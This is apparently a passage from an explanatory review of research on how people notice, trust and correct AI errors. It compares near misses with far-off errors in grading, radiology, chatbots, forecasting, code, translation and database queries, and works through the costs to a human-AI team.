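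Teachers didn't score the work before seeing the 5, so we can't calculate a weight of advice from these results. No group graded the exercise without a suggested score either, so some of the remaining gap may reflect how teachers normally grade. A teacher who finds 2 out of 10 discouraging might give a 4 regardless of the suggestion, which could explain why the gaps were larger in the lenient version. The comparison between labels doesn't have this problem, since both groups saw the same work and the same suggested score.

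It's less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect on harsh scores to teachers' belief that the AI was competent and responsible. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human grader's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They collected these ratings after teachers had given their scores, and they call the analysis suggestive.

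The researchers varied the direction of the error but not its size, which they propose varying in future work. They also argue that experts who miss visible grading errors are even less likely to detect subtler ones. That is plausible, but a subtler error may also leave less to correct. A teacher who accepted a 7 for work worth 8 would leave a gap of 1, smaller than the average gap in any of the four groups.

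### Radiologists who see a wrong category

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS. The experiments below used categories 1 to 5, where a higher number means a stronger suspicion of cancer. The steps are unequal, so an error of one category can be trivial or important. Categories 1 and 2 are clinically interchangeable, but a change from 2 to 3 can mean extra follow-up for the patient.

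In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
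| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. But the table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the difference may be because correct suggestions helped. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

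*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers rated brain scans for signs of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating, "unremarkable", 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave it 63% of the time in both conditions. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

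Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) find in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. This can be consistent with the earlier results, because a person can use an AI too little overall and still follow its mistakes. If the AI's predictions should get a weight of 0.9 and a radiologist gives them 0.3, she loses much of their benefit and still moves 30% of the way towards each error.

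Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, and less experienced radiologists with more experienced ones. Neither comparison shows whether a suggestion that is off by two categories pulls people further than one that is off by one category.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the AI's error in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*. They gave 92 radiologists 15 mammogram examinations, with an AI-suggested category for each breast. Six of the 30 suggestions were wrong by one category, and two were wrong by two. The radiologists tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions, whether or not they could see an explanation, and whether a video had encouraged them to trust or doubt AI.

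With only two larger errors, any difference could come from those two mammograms rather than from the size of the errors. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues kept the number low to make the errors realistic and because they worried that many large ones would lead radiologists to ignore the AI altogether. This makes the effect of size harder to study, because an experiment with enough large errors to measure it may also change how people treat the AI's other suggestions.

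Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used much larger errors in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases with AI estimates of cancer risk. Each case had a reasonable estimate and a misleading one, and each resident saw one of the two. The misleading estimates differed from the reasonable ones by 33 to 80 percentage points (median 41).

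Residents early in their training recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was misleading. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. When the estimate was misleading, advanced residents' median confidence in it fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. People seem to need some expertise to recognise that even an error of 33 percentage points or more is large.

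These errors varied widely in size, but Dusunceli Atman and colleagues didn't analyse whether size mattered. Their data could support only a rough answer, because an error's size depended partly on the type of case. A reasonable estimate for an intermediate case lay between 33% and 66%, so a misleading one could be at most 67 points away. The 80-point error must therefore have come from a clearly benign or clearly malignant case, which residents may find easier to judge regardless of the AI's estimate.

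## How does the distance of an error change trust and later use?

When people can see that an AI's answer is useless, they lose more trust in the AI if the answer also completely misses the point. With forecasts, where people later learn the true number, a small error already causes much of the loss of trust, and each further unit of error adds less to it. Participants in these experiments could see the errors or learned about them. An unnoticed near miss probably doesn't lower trust, but no experiment here tests that.

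### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asked and displays its answer, rather than composing a new one. People at ParentData have checked the prepared answers, so when Dewey makes a mistake, it shows the parent a good answer to a different question.

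Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked for pairs of mistakes that were equally unhelpful but differed in how silly they were. In one pair, two parents wanted to know which brand of car seat to buy. The chatbot Dewey told one parent where in the car to install a seat and gave the other advice about brands of baby food.

To find such pairs, Dreyfuss and Raux labelled about 2,200 real conversations by hand. They found around 40 pairs in which two people asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Parents then rated how useful each answer was, from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which both answers had the same low median usefulness but very different ratings for reasonableness.

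In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read five conversations. The first three were helpful and the same for everyone. The last two were failures from the selected pairs. For each pair, 451 participants saw the more reasonable failure and 454 saw the less reasonable one. After every conversation, participants estimated how often Dewey would answer a parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. At the end, they chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a large collection of parenting articles. The researchers matched internet addresses to see who used Dewey in the next three weeks.

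| Outcome | More reasonable errors | Less reasonable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in expected accuracy | baseline | 80% larger |
| Fall in trust | baseline | 75% larger |
| Chose the link to Dewey | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The difference in link choice is fairly reliable (p = 0.005). The difference in later use is much less certain, because the percentages correspond to about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. With 14 people instead of 15, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

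Participants were also reading other people's conversations, so they had not wasted their own time on a useless answer. Someone who urgently needs a car seat might find both mistakes equally annoying.

### Reading an AI's mistakes like a person's

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the result with what they call human projection, meaning that people judge an AI's mistakes as they would a person's. An absurd mistake by a person is strong evidence of incompetence, because competent people rarely make such mistakes.

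Suppose a parent asks a human librarian questions, and the librarian is equally likely to be good or poor. Out of 100 questions, a good librarian misinterprets 5 in an understandable way and 1 absurdly, while a poor librarian misinterprets 15 in an understandable way and 10 absurdly. An understandable mistake is three times as likely to come from a poor librarian, so after one, the parent should lower the chance that the librarian is good from 50% to 25%. An absurd mistake is ten times as likely to come from a poor librarian, so after one, she should lower the chance from 50% to 9%.

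This reasoning can fail with Dewey because both kinds of mistake come from the same matching process. Dewey displays the answer that scores highest on its measure of similarity, which differs from a human's. "Which car seat brand is best?" and "Which baby food brand is best?" share most of their words, so software might treat them as close. A parent who asked about car seats could then get the baby food answer, which would look absurd but be weak evidence of how often Dewey finds the right match. Users rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, so the parents who turned away from it gave up a good tool.

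However, Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that human projection is irrational. Most users know little about how an AI works, and human behaviour may be the best guide they have. If an AI's absurd mistakes come with a high overall error rate, a larger fall in trust is justified.

The researchers also tested the idea with school maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of 414 problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Participants expected it to do worse on the problems that people found hard, but it was no more likely to fail on those. Participants also lowered their expectations more when they saw it fail on a problem that people found easy.

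How an AI is presented may affect how strongly people project. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems to either a human or an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems and the AI did better on the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a "black box". The experiment had only 117 participants, but it suggests that projection can also make people trust an AI too much, since the AI's success on hard problems led some of them to expect success on easy ones.

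### More errors, or errors on easier tasks?

Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors on easy tasks also make people less willing to pay for an AI. Their 577 participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The errors were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

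More errors led to lower bids. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were small but statistically significant in one-sided tests. If participants had expected the success rate they had just seen and cared only about expected earnings, they would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. But they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so low bids may also reflect doubts about their own ability.

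Participants bid $0.23 on average after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The effect of difficulty did not grow when there were several errors. The estimate of difficulty's effect is imprecise, so easy-task errors could still lower bids by about as much as two additional errors do.

This may not contradict the maths experiment, which measured expectations rather than payments. Anthis and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on easy tasks lowered those expectations slightly more. Participants also saw a summary of the error rate before they bid, which may have drawn their attention to the number of errors rather than their pattern.

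Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with strange weaknesses if they can learn what those weaknesses are. A calculator can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it for sums because they know what it can do. By this account, an absurd error might reduce trust less if users could tell which questions lead to such errors.

Neither the maths experiment nor the diagram experiment varied how far an error was from the correct answer, so both provide only indirect evidence about the effects of error distance.

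### Distance or resemblance to human mistakes?

The parenting experiment has a related problem. In their theory, Dreyfuss and Raux define an answer's reasonableness as its similarity in meaning to the closest useful answer, which is a form of error distance. But they measured it by asking whether a reasonable human might make the same mistake. Advice about installing a car seat is both closer to a useful answer than advice about baby food and a more human mistake, so either property could explain why it did less damage.

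An error's resemblance to human mistakes seems to matter even when its distance from the correct answer doesn't vary. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, studied three yes-or-no tasks, in which every wrong answer is equally far from the correct one. The tasks were to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and predict whether a speed dater wanted a second date. There were 901 participants in total, about a third of whom only helped to measure how hard each question was.

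The researchers built decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. A human-like aid was wrong on the questions that most people also got wrong. An "anti human-like" aid was wrong on the questions that people found easiest, and a third kind made errors at random. Participants answered 25 questions with feedback, to learn about the aid, and then 25 without feedback. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and could then change their answer.

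People rated the aids with more human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable, although all the aids were equally accurate. When an aid disagreed with them, people were also more likely to change their answer if its errors were more human-like. But aids with less human-like errors disagreed with people more often, so people changed more answers overall when using those aids.

People may also have resisted these aids because they were confident in their own answers. An aid that fails on easy questions often disagrees with people who are right and have good reason to feel sure, so they might reject its advice even if they don't particularly distrust the aid.

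An experiment to separate distance from human-likeness in Dewey's case would need human-like and strange versions of both near misses and far-off errors.

Some parents may also not have realised that the more reasonable answers were useless. Dreyfuss and Raux warned the parents who rated usefulness that some answers might look useful at a glance. In the main experiment, participants rated Dewey after each conversation rather than the answer. A participant who skimmed the advice on installing a car seat could have counted it as a success. Part of the difference in trust would then come from overlooked errors, not from people being more forgiving of reasonable ones.

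### When people learn the true number

A forecast is different because the outcome eventually shows exactly how wrong it was. Research on algorithm aversion has long used forecasts. In an influential study described in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, people who saw an algorithm make errors became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster who did worse. In one task, the human's errors were nearly twice as large as the algorithm's.

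Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, offer an explanation based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so each extra unit bothers them less than the one before. As Chicago Booth summarises it, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels greater than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

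People with this attitude want a forecaster with a good chance of being almost exactly right. In some of the studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. When the researchers made the outcome harder to predict, the algorithm was exactly right less often and participants chose their own forecasts more often. This held even among those who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that better technology alone won't persuade people to use algorithms where outcomes are inherently uncertain.

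Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, measured the effect more directly in 16 studies. In one, participants imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots. They rated how happy they would be with predictions that were off by 0 to 5. In another, they rated how happy a man called Jim would be after betting on the roll of a die. The table gives the average ratings of participants who passed a comprehension check, on a scale from −4 (very unhappy) to 4 (very happy).

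| Error | Flower | Die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −1.96 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −2.15 |
| 3 | −1.03 | −2.29 |
| 4 | −1.60 | −2.46 |
| 5 | −2.11 | −2.60 |

The first unit of error accounts for just under half of the total fall in happiness with the flower, and about 89% with the die. Dietvorst suggests that dice games make people think of a prediction as simply right or wrong. People might think of a catering total the same way, since a bill is either correct or not. If so, a manager who learned that £485 was wrong might lose nearly as much trust in the AI as if its answer had been £975.

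These ratings measure satisfaction with a single prediction, not trust in whoever made it. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a representative survey, also provides some contrary evidence about errors in general, since it found no sign of diminishing sensitivity to each additional expected error. But that survey concerned how many errors people would accept, not how large each error is.

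### A steady forecaster or an erratic one?

Diminishing sensitivity can lead people to choose an erratic forecaster over a steady one. Suppose the office manager needs a daily forecast of how many lunches to order. A steady AI is always off by one, while an erratic AI is exactly right on half the days and off by two on the rest, so both are off by one on average. A third, wild AI is exactly right on 20% of days, off by four on 40% and off by eight on 40%.

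Her preference depends on how much each error bothers her. The next table compares the average annoyance from each AI under three assumptions.

| How annoyance grows with error | Steady AI | Erratic AI | Wild AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the error | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| With its square root (diminishing) | 1 | 0.71 | 1.93 |
| With its square (increasing) | 1 | 2 | 32 |

If her annoyance grows with the square root of the error, the erratic AI's average is half of √2, or about 0.71, because it is off by two on half the days and doesn't annoy her on the rest. With this diminishing sensitivity, she prefers the erratic AI to the steady one. But she still prefers the steady AI to the wild one, whose large errors outweigh its few perfect days.

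In one study by Dietvorst, 501 participants made 20 predictions, and after each one they saw a statistical model's prediction and the correct answer. They then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus. When the model was always off by one, 36% chose it, compared with 51% when it was off by zero or two with equal probability. Both models offered the same expected bonus. Participants' own predictions were worse, with an average error of 1.77, so those who rejected the model that was always off by one probably lost money.

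In a study with 504 other participants, 92% chose a model that was always off by one over a model with the wild AI's pattern of errors. So most people care about more than whether predictions are exactly right.

When people chose between a model that was exact six times out of nine and one that was never exact, 87% chose the often-exact model, although it would have earned them slightly less on average (about $1.01 against $1.07 per prediction). The often-exact model made a few large errors but had a smaller average error, so people who minded every unit of error equally would have chosen it too. This result looks more dramatic than the comparison between the steady and erratic models, but it is less informative because those two models had the same average error.

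### Do the two findings conflict?

Dreyfuss and Raux found that errors further from a useful answer do more damage, while Dietvorst found that the first unit of error does the most. The findings are compatible because, under diminishing sensitivity, each additional unit of error does less damage than the last but still does some. In both of Dietvorst's rating studies, happiness kept falling as the error grew.

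The parenting experiment also supports diminishing sensitivity, but only very weakly, because nobody knows whether reasonable errors were as far in meaning from helpful answers as unreasonable errors were from reasonable ones. Unreasonable errors lowered expectations 1.8 times as much as reasonable errors did. So if going from a helpful answer to a reasonable error lowered expectations by 1 unit, going from there to an unreasonable error lowered them by another 0.8.

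The experiments also differ in what people can infer from an error. A forecast can miss because of bad luck, as with a die roll, so a large error needn't mean that the forecaster is incompetent. Luck is a poor explanation for a chatbot answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food. People may therefore see a large forecasting error as a disappointing result, but an irrelevant answer as evidence that the AI doesn't understand them. Distance could then matter more for chatbots than for forecasts, though no study here compares the two directly.

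The studies also differ in how people learn of an error. Dietvorst told participants the correct number, so an error of one was as easy to notice as an error of eight. Parents reading Dewey's answers had to notice for themselves that an answer was useless. A slight error would be obvious in the forecasting studies but easy to miss in a conversation.

### Errors that nobody notices

In the legal and chatbot experiments, people overlooked near misses more often than far-off errors, so an AI whose errors are mostly near misses should seem more accurate than it is.

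Suppose the manager checks 100 totals, of which 10 are wrong, and that she catches 40% of near misses and 80% of far-off errors, as in the model experiment. If all 10 errors are near misses, she finds four and the AI seems 96% accurate. If all 10 are far-off errors, she finds eight and it seems 92% accurate. The AI's true accuracy is 90% in both cases. False alarms would make it seem slightly less accurate in each case.

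Suppose she stops checking any AI that seems at least 95% accurate. She would stop checking the one that makes near misses and keep checking the other, even though they are wrong equally often. If she instead checked the near-miss AI less carefully, she would find fewer of its errors, and it would seem even more accurate.

This is an inference, since no experiment in this section measured trust after errors that participants had demonstrably overlooked. Anthis and colleagues told participants how many diagrams had failed. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave feedback in the first half of their experiment, then withheld it so that participants would be less likely to change their view of the aid. The pixel experiment by Love and colleagues comes closer, since people seem to have discounted the bad recommendations mostly after seeing the true figures.

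The manager can also discover a near miss later, for example when the caterer complains about a payment. Diminishing sensitivity suggests that she could then lose much of the trust in the AI that she would have lost after a far-off error. She might lose even more if she began to wonder how many other wrong totals she had approved.

The effect of near misses on later use may therefore depend on how soon people learn the correct answer. A manager who uses an AI to forecast lunch orders learns the actual number every day, so if the forecast is always off by one, the manager may switch to a more erratic AI that is no better on average. People might go on using an AI for years to summarise contracts despite its small errors, because nobody compares the summaries with the contracts.

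## Which errors cost a human-AI team more?

Near misses do more total harm to a team when they are common and every overlooked error does about the same harm. A few far-off errors can do more total harm if each one is much more harmful. Near misses tend to take less work to fix, but someone has to find them first.

### The cost of 1,000 outputs

Suppose the office manager checks 1,000 AI totals, of which 100 are near misses and 20 are far-off errors. If she catches 40% of near misses and 80% of far-off errors, as in the model experiment, she overlooks 60 near misses and 4 far-off errors. If each overlooked error does one unit of harm, the near misses do 60 units in total and the far-off errors do 4. The far-off total rises to 200 if each overlooked far-off error does 50 units of harm. The totals are equal when an overlooked far-off error does 15 times as much harm as an overlooked near miss.

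The comparison is different for a single error. With those figures, the team loses an average of 0.6 per near miss (a 60% chance of losing 1) and 10 per far-off error (a 20% chance of losing 50). If the AI made one fewer far-off error, it could make 16 more near misses and the team would still lose less on average.

Overlooked errors are only part of the cost. For each type of error, the full cost is:

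number of errors × [(1 − detection rate) × severity + detection rate × repair cost]

The total cost also includes checking time and false alarms. Suppose one unit of cost is £10 and the manager's time costs £30 an hour. She spends 6 seconds checking each total, 2 minutes correcting a near miss and 10 minutes replacing a far-off answer. She also wrongly doubts 10% of the 880 correct totals and spends 5 minutes on each of those.

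| Source of cost | Calculation | If an overlooked far-off error costs £10 | If it costs £500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses overlooked | 60 × £10 | £600 | £600 |
| Near misses corrected | 40 × £1 | £40 | £40 |
| Far-off errors overlooked | 4 × £10 or £500 | £40 | £2,000 |
| Far-off errors replaced | 16 × £5 | £80 | £80 |
| False alarms | 88 × £2.50 | £220 | £220 |
| Checking | 1,000 × £0.05 | £50 | £50 |
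| Total | | £1,030 | £2,990 |

False alarms burden the team more here than both kinds of repair combined, because most totals are correct and so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose the manager could catch every error by spending an extra minute on each total, at a cost of £500. Leaving false alarms aside, she would save £560 if every overlooked error cost £10, which barely justifies the expense. She would save £2,520 if overlooked far-off errors cost £500 each.

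The table gives every near miss the same severity, but in practice a small error can do great harm. If one of the 60 overlooked near misses cost £2,000, as a wrong dose easily could, near misses would again cost more than far-off errors. The detection rates would probably change too, since people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

### When a nearly correct answer saves work

In the example, correcting a near miss takes the manager 8 minutes less than replacing a far-off answer, which saves £4 per error. She saves £160 on the 40 near misses she catches, far less than the £600 she loses on the 60 she overlooks. She would have to catch about 71% of near misses for the savings to match the losses.

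Programmers see value in code that is wrong but easy to fix. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) recruited 49 programmers at a large technology company and gave each 12 short Python tasks. For each task, participants saw a correct program beside an AI-written one. They judged whether the two did the same thing, then rated how useful the AI's program would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct.

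Of the 213 AI programs that failed their tests, participants rated 90 (42%) as at least "somewhat useful". One failed program counted even and odd numbers, and a programmer could fix it by taking an absolute value. Usefulness ratings correlated slightly more strongly with effort ratings (0.94) than with accuracy ratings (0.87). The same people gave all the ratings one after another, which may have strengthened these correlations.

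The 42% reflects how valuable wrong code seemed to people who could see the correct version beside it. At work, a programmer would first have to notice that the code was wrong and find out why. Participants also estimated the effort of fixing the code without actually fixing it. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many tasks on which the AI's code failed its tests but closely resembled the correct program, or passed but didn't resemble it, so the share could be different for ordinary failures.

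This is compatible with the complaints in the Stack Overflow survey about almost-right code, since code can be a useful start and still be tedious to debug.

Translators often correct a machine's draft, called post-editing, instead of translating from scratch. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) reports that post-editing cut translation time by 63% and produced translations of similar quality. The translators paused much less often, but their average pause was 12% longer. A flawed draft can therefore save a lot of work, although this comparison doesn't separate slightly wrong drafts from badly wrong ones.

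### Why a small edit can take a long time

If repair time grew steadily with the number of edits, edit distance would be enough to predict it. Dibia and colleagues tested this with a measure of similarity between the AI's program and the correct one:

edit similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer program)

The similarity of the AI's code to a reference solution correlated only moderately with the effort that programmers expected (0.48). Whether the code passed its tests was a better guide (0.62), even though that measure ignores how much of the code is wrong. One reason may be that a task can have several correct solutions, so an AI's program might look nothing like the reference and still need only one small fix.

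Editors also spend much of their time reading sentences and deciding whether to change them. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors as they corrected the grammar of thousands of sentences. The editors took 31 seconds on average to correct an original sentence and about 27 seconds if software had corrected it first. The software saved so little time probably because the editors still had to read each sentence and decide whether anything was wrong.

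Vadehra and colleagues then tried to predict the correction times from the number and type of edits and the length of the sentence. Their best predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, explaining about a third of the variation, and were off by 16 seconds or more on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in rewritten phrases added about 10 seconds to the correction time, while the same increase in spelling corrections added about 2.

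An edit count also compares only the first draft with the final text, so if a translator changes a phrase three times, the count misses the first two versions. Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, recorded the eye movements and keystrokes of 13 professional translators and 10 students as they corrected translations from English into Dutch. The kinds of error that increased the edit count differed from those that increased other signs of effort, such as time and pauses. Problems with coherence, meaning and sentence structure were good indicators of effort.

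People also edit text that may not need it. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) gave 15 professional translators Czech drafts from 13 machine translation systems and mixed in finished human translations without labelling them as human. On a scale where 1 means the translator changed nothing, machine drafts scored 0.75 on average and human translations 0.90. Some changes to the human translations may have fixed real faults, but others were probably a matter of taste. Edit rates also depend on who is editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), the average edit rate was more than 10 points higher for language-technology experts than for translators.

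Zouhar and colleagues found that translators made fewer changes to drafts from better systems, but didn't reliably finish them sooner. In 2016, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn had found that each extra point on a standard quality score cut the time per word by 3% to 4%. They had deliberately made their systems worse, in evenly spaced steps. Most of the systems in Zouhar and colleagues' study were good and scored close together, so differences in time would have been harder to detect. Their timings also included some of the translators' breaks, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers filtered them out.

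Other evidence supports simple measures. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* reports moderate to strong correlations between three automatic quality scores and the translators' effort. Such scores may be good enough to tell a poor draft from a good one, but they seem much less useful for predicting which of two nearly correct drafts will be quicker to fix.

### Finding and fixing a wrong database query

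A person who knows that an answer is wrong may still fail to fix it. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied four AI systems that turn ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The most accurate system used OpenAI's GPT-4 and got 304 queries wrong, of which 58 (19%) were one word away from the correct query.

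The researchers then gave 26 people, from beginners to experienced SQL users, 45 minutes to repair wrong queries from three AI systems. Participants repaired 56% of the queries correctly, and successful repairs took just under two minutes on average. The researchers excluded skipped queries from this rate, so the true success rate was probably a little lower.

Every query in this experiment was wrong, so participants only had to find and fix the fault. If the manager's repairs also succeeded only 56% of the time, about 18 of the 40 near misses she caught would still be wrong. Her detection rate would then make the team look more effective than it was.

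Participants sometimes had help from step-by-step explanations of the query, a diagram of it, or a chatbot that offered to fix it. None of these significantly improved accuracy or speed overall. Most participants said the explanations helped them find faults, but half said the explanations didn't help them repair the query. The tool with the explanations let people choose a replacement for a wrong word from a menu, but they had to add or rearrange parts of the query by hand.

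In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 42 professional post-editors draft translations with likely errors highlighted. How well the highlights worked depended on the language, the subject and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people differed only modestly in effect from automatic ones.

Ning and colleagues suggest that people do better with faults confined to one place, such as a wrong value in a filter, than with faults that involve several tables. If so, whether a fault is confined to one place would predict repair effort better than the number of edits does, but their results conflict. They report a success rate for wrong values of 33% in one table and 61% in another.

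Their examples also show that a query can be close to correct while its result is far off. When someone asked for television channels with high definition, the system based on GPT-4 searched for "Yes" with the wrong capitalisation. Because of this small error, the search would probably return an empty list, which is hard to miss. One participant said that an empty result had alerted them to a problem.

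In another example, someone asked how many games all the students had played. The system counted the entries in one table instead of adding up the games recorded in another. This query needs more changes than the first to correct, but it returns an ordinary-looking number. A person who reads only the results would probably catch the first error and miss the second, so the detection rates in the cost formula should be based on what the checker sees.

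### When both AIs are wrong

A second AI gives a person another chance to notice an error, because the two answers may differ. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On the team questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer.

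| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AIs on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than the players alone, and slightly better than someone who always knew which AI to follow. Yet only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI answers. The players usually had good reason to follow an AI, because at least one of the two was right on 77.6% of questions.

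Both AIs were wrong on the other 22.4% of questions, where a team could be right only by giving an answer that neither AI gave. If these percentages all cover the same questions, teams did that on at most 7.7% of questions. They must have ended up with an AI's wrong answer on at least 14.7%, about four fifths of the questions they got wrong.

Players gave up a correct first answer in only 8 of the 62 cases (12.9%) where neither AI agreed with it. By contrast, 14.7% of the 1,440 recorded answers is about 210, so most of the damage came from questions where players did not start with a correct answer.

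A second AI can also falsely reassure people. In a small set of 31 cases, the players' first answer was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other AI was right. Players failed to switch to the correct answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 3.9% of all cases in which they were wrong and an AI offered the correct answer.

A second AI would help the manager most if its mistakes differed from the first one's. If both gave £485, she would probably accept it unless she had already done the sum. Gor and colleagues didn't measure error distance, so their results can't show whether matching near misses are more persuasive than matching far-off errors.

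### Predictable errors and near misses

An error is predictable if the checker can tell where it is likely to occur before checking the answer. Predictable errors can be close to the correct answer or far from it. If an AI always adds £10 to the bill, the manager can subtract £10, and if it always puts the decimal point one place too far to the right, she can move it back. Both errors take almost no effort to fix once she knows the pattern. If the AI adds £10 to only some bills, she can't apply the same correction to all of them.

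Predictable errors are also cheaper to check for. Suppose all 100 near misses in the earlier example fall on the 200 orders that include a delivery charge. With quick checks, near misses cost the manager £640. If she spent an extra minute on each of the 1,000 orders and caught every error, they would cost her £600, with £500 for her time and £100 for repairs. If she knew that the near misses occurred only on orders with a delivery charge, she could spend the extra minute on just those 200 orders and reduce the cost to £200.

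The quiz teams learned to use such patterns. On some questions, an AI could answer for its team without asking and lose points if it was wrong, but teams could silence an AI to prevent this. One team did so immediately after an AI answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ. Teams silenced AIs up to 30% more often on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing them. But 73% of these decisions came later than ideal, when the AI might already have lost the team points.

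Players also got better at choosing between the AIs. When the two disagreed, players picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time by the end. Players who relied on the AIs' confidence scores to choose between conflicting answers were right only about half the time. Gor and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which teams did better when people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate.

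AI errors can be concentrated enough that knowing where they occur is valuable. Some database questions require a query that joins two lists of results with the command UNION. The system based on GPT-4 got this part wrong in 62.5% of the queries that needed it, or about 10 out of 16. It chose the wrong columns to display in only about 4% of queries. Someone who knew this could check every question that required UNION, but only if they knew enough about databases to recognise one.

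*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that few researchers have compared patterns of error directly. The cost model suggests that the pattern could matter more than the number of errors. Suppose a second AI made only 60 near misses, but scattered them across all 1,000 orders. With quick checks, the manager would overlook 36 and correct 24, at a cost of £384. The other AI's 100 near misses, all on orders with a delivery charge, would cost her only £200.

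## Can an AI checker catch the errors that people miss?

The office manager could ask a second AI to check the first one's totals. It would help her most by catching £485, since she can usually reject £4,750 herself. Models can find many errors, but some evidence suggests that, like people, they miss small errors more often than large ones, and some models reject nearly everything that is correct. None of the studies below had people and models look for the same errors, so the benefit of adding an AI checker to a person's own check must be partly calculated.

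### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose the manager overlooks 60% of near misses, as in the model experiment, and an AI checker overlooks 50%. The share that both overlook depends on how much they tend to overlook the same ones.

| Overlap | Near misses that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| She also misses every error the AI misses | 50 |
| Their misses are independent | 60% × 50% = 30 |
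| Their misses overlap as little as possible | 60 + 50 − 100 = 10 |

The third figure can't be lower because 60 misses and 50 misses add up to 110, so at least 10 of the 100 errors must appear on both lists.

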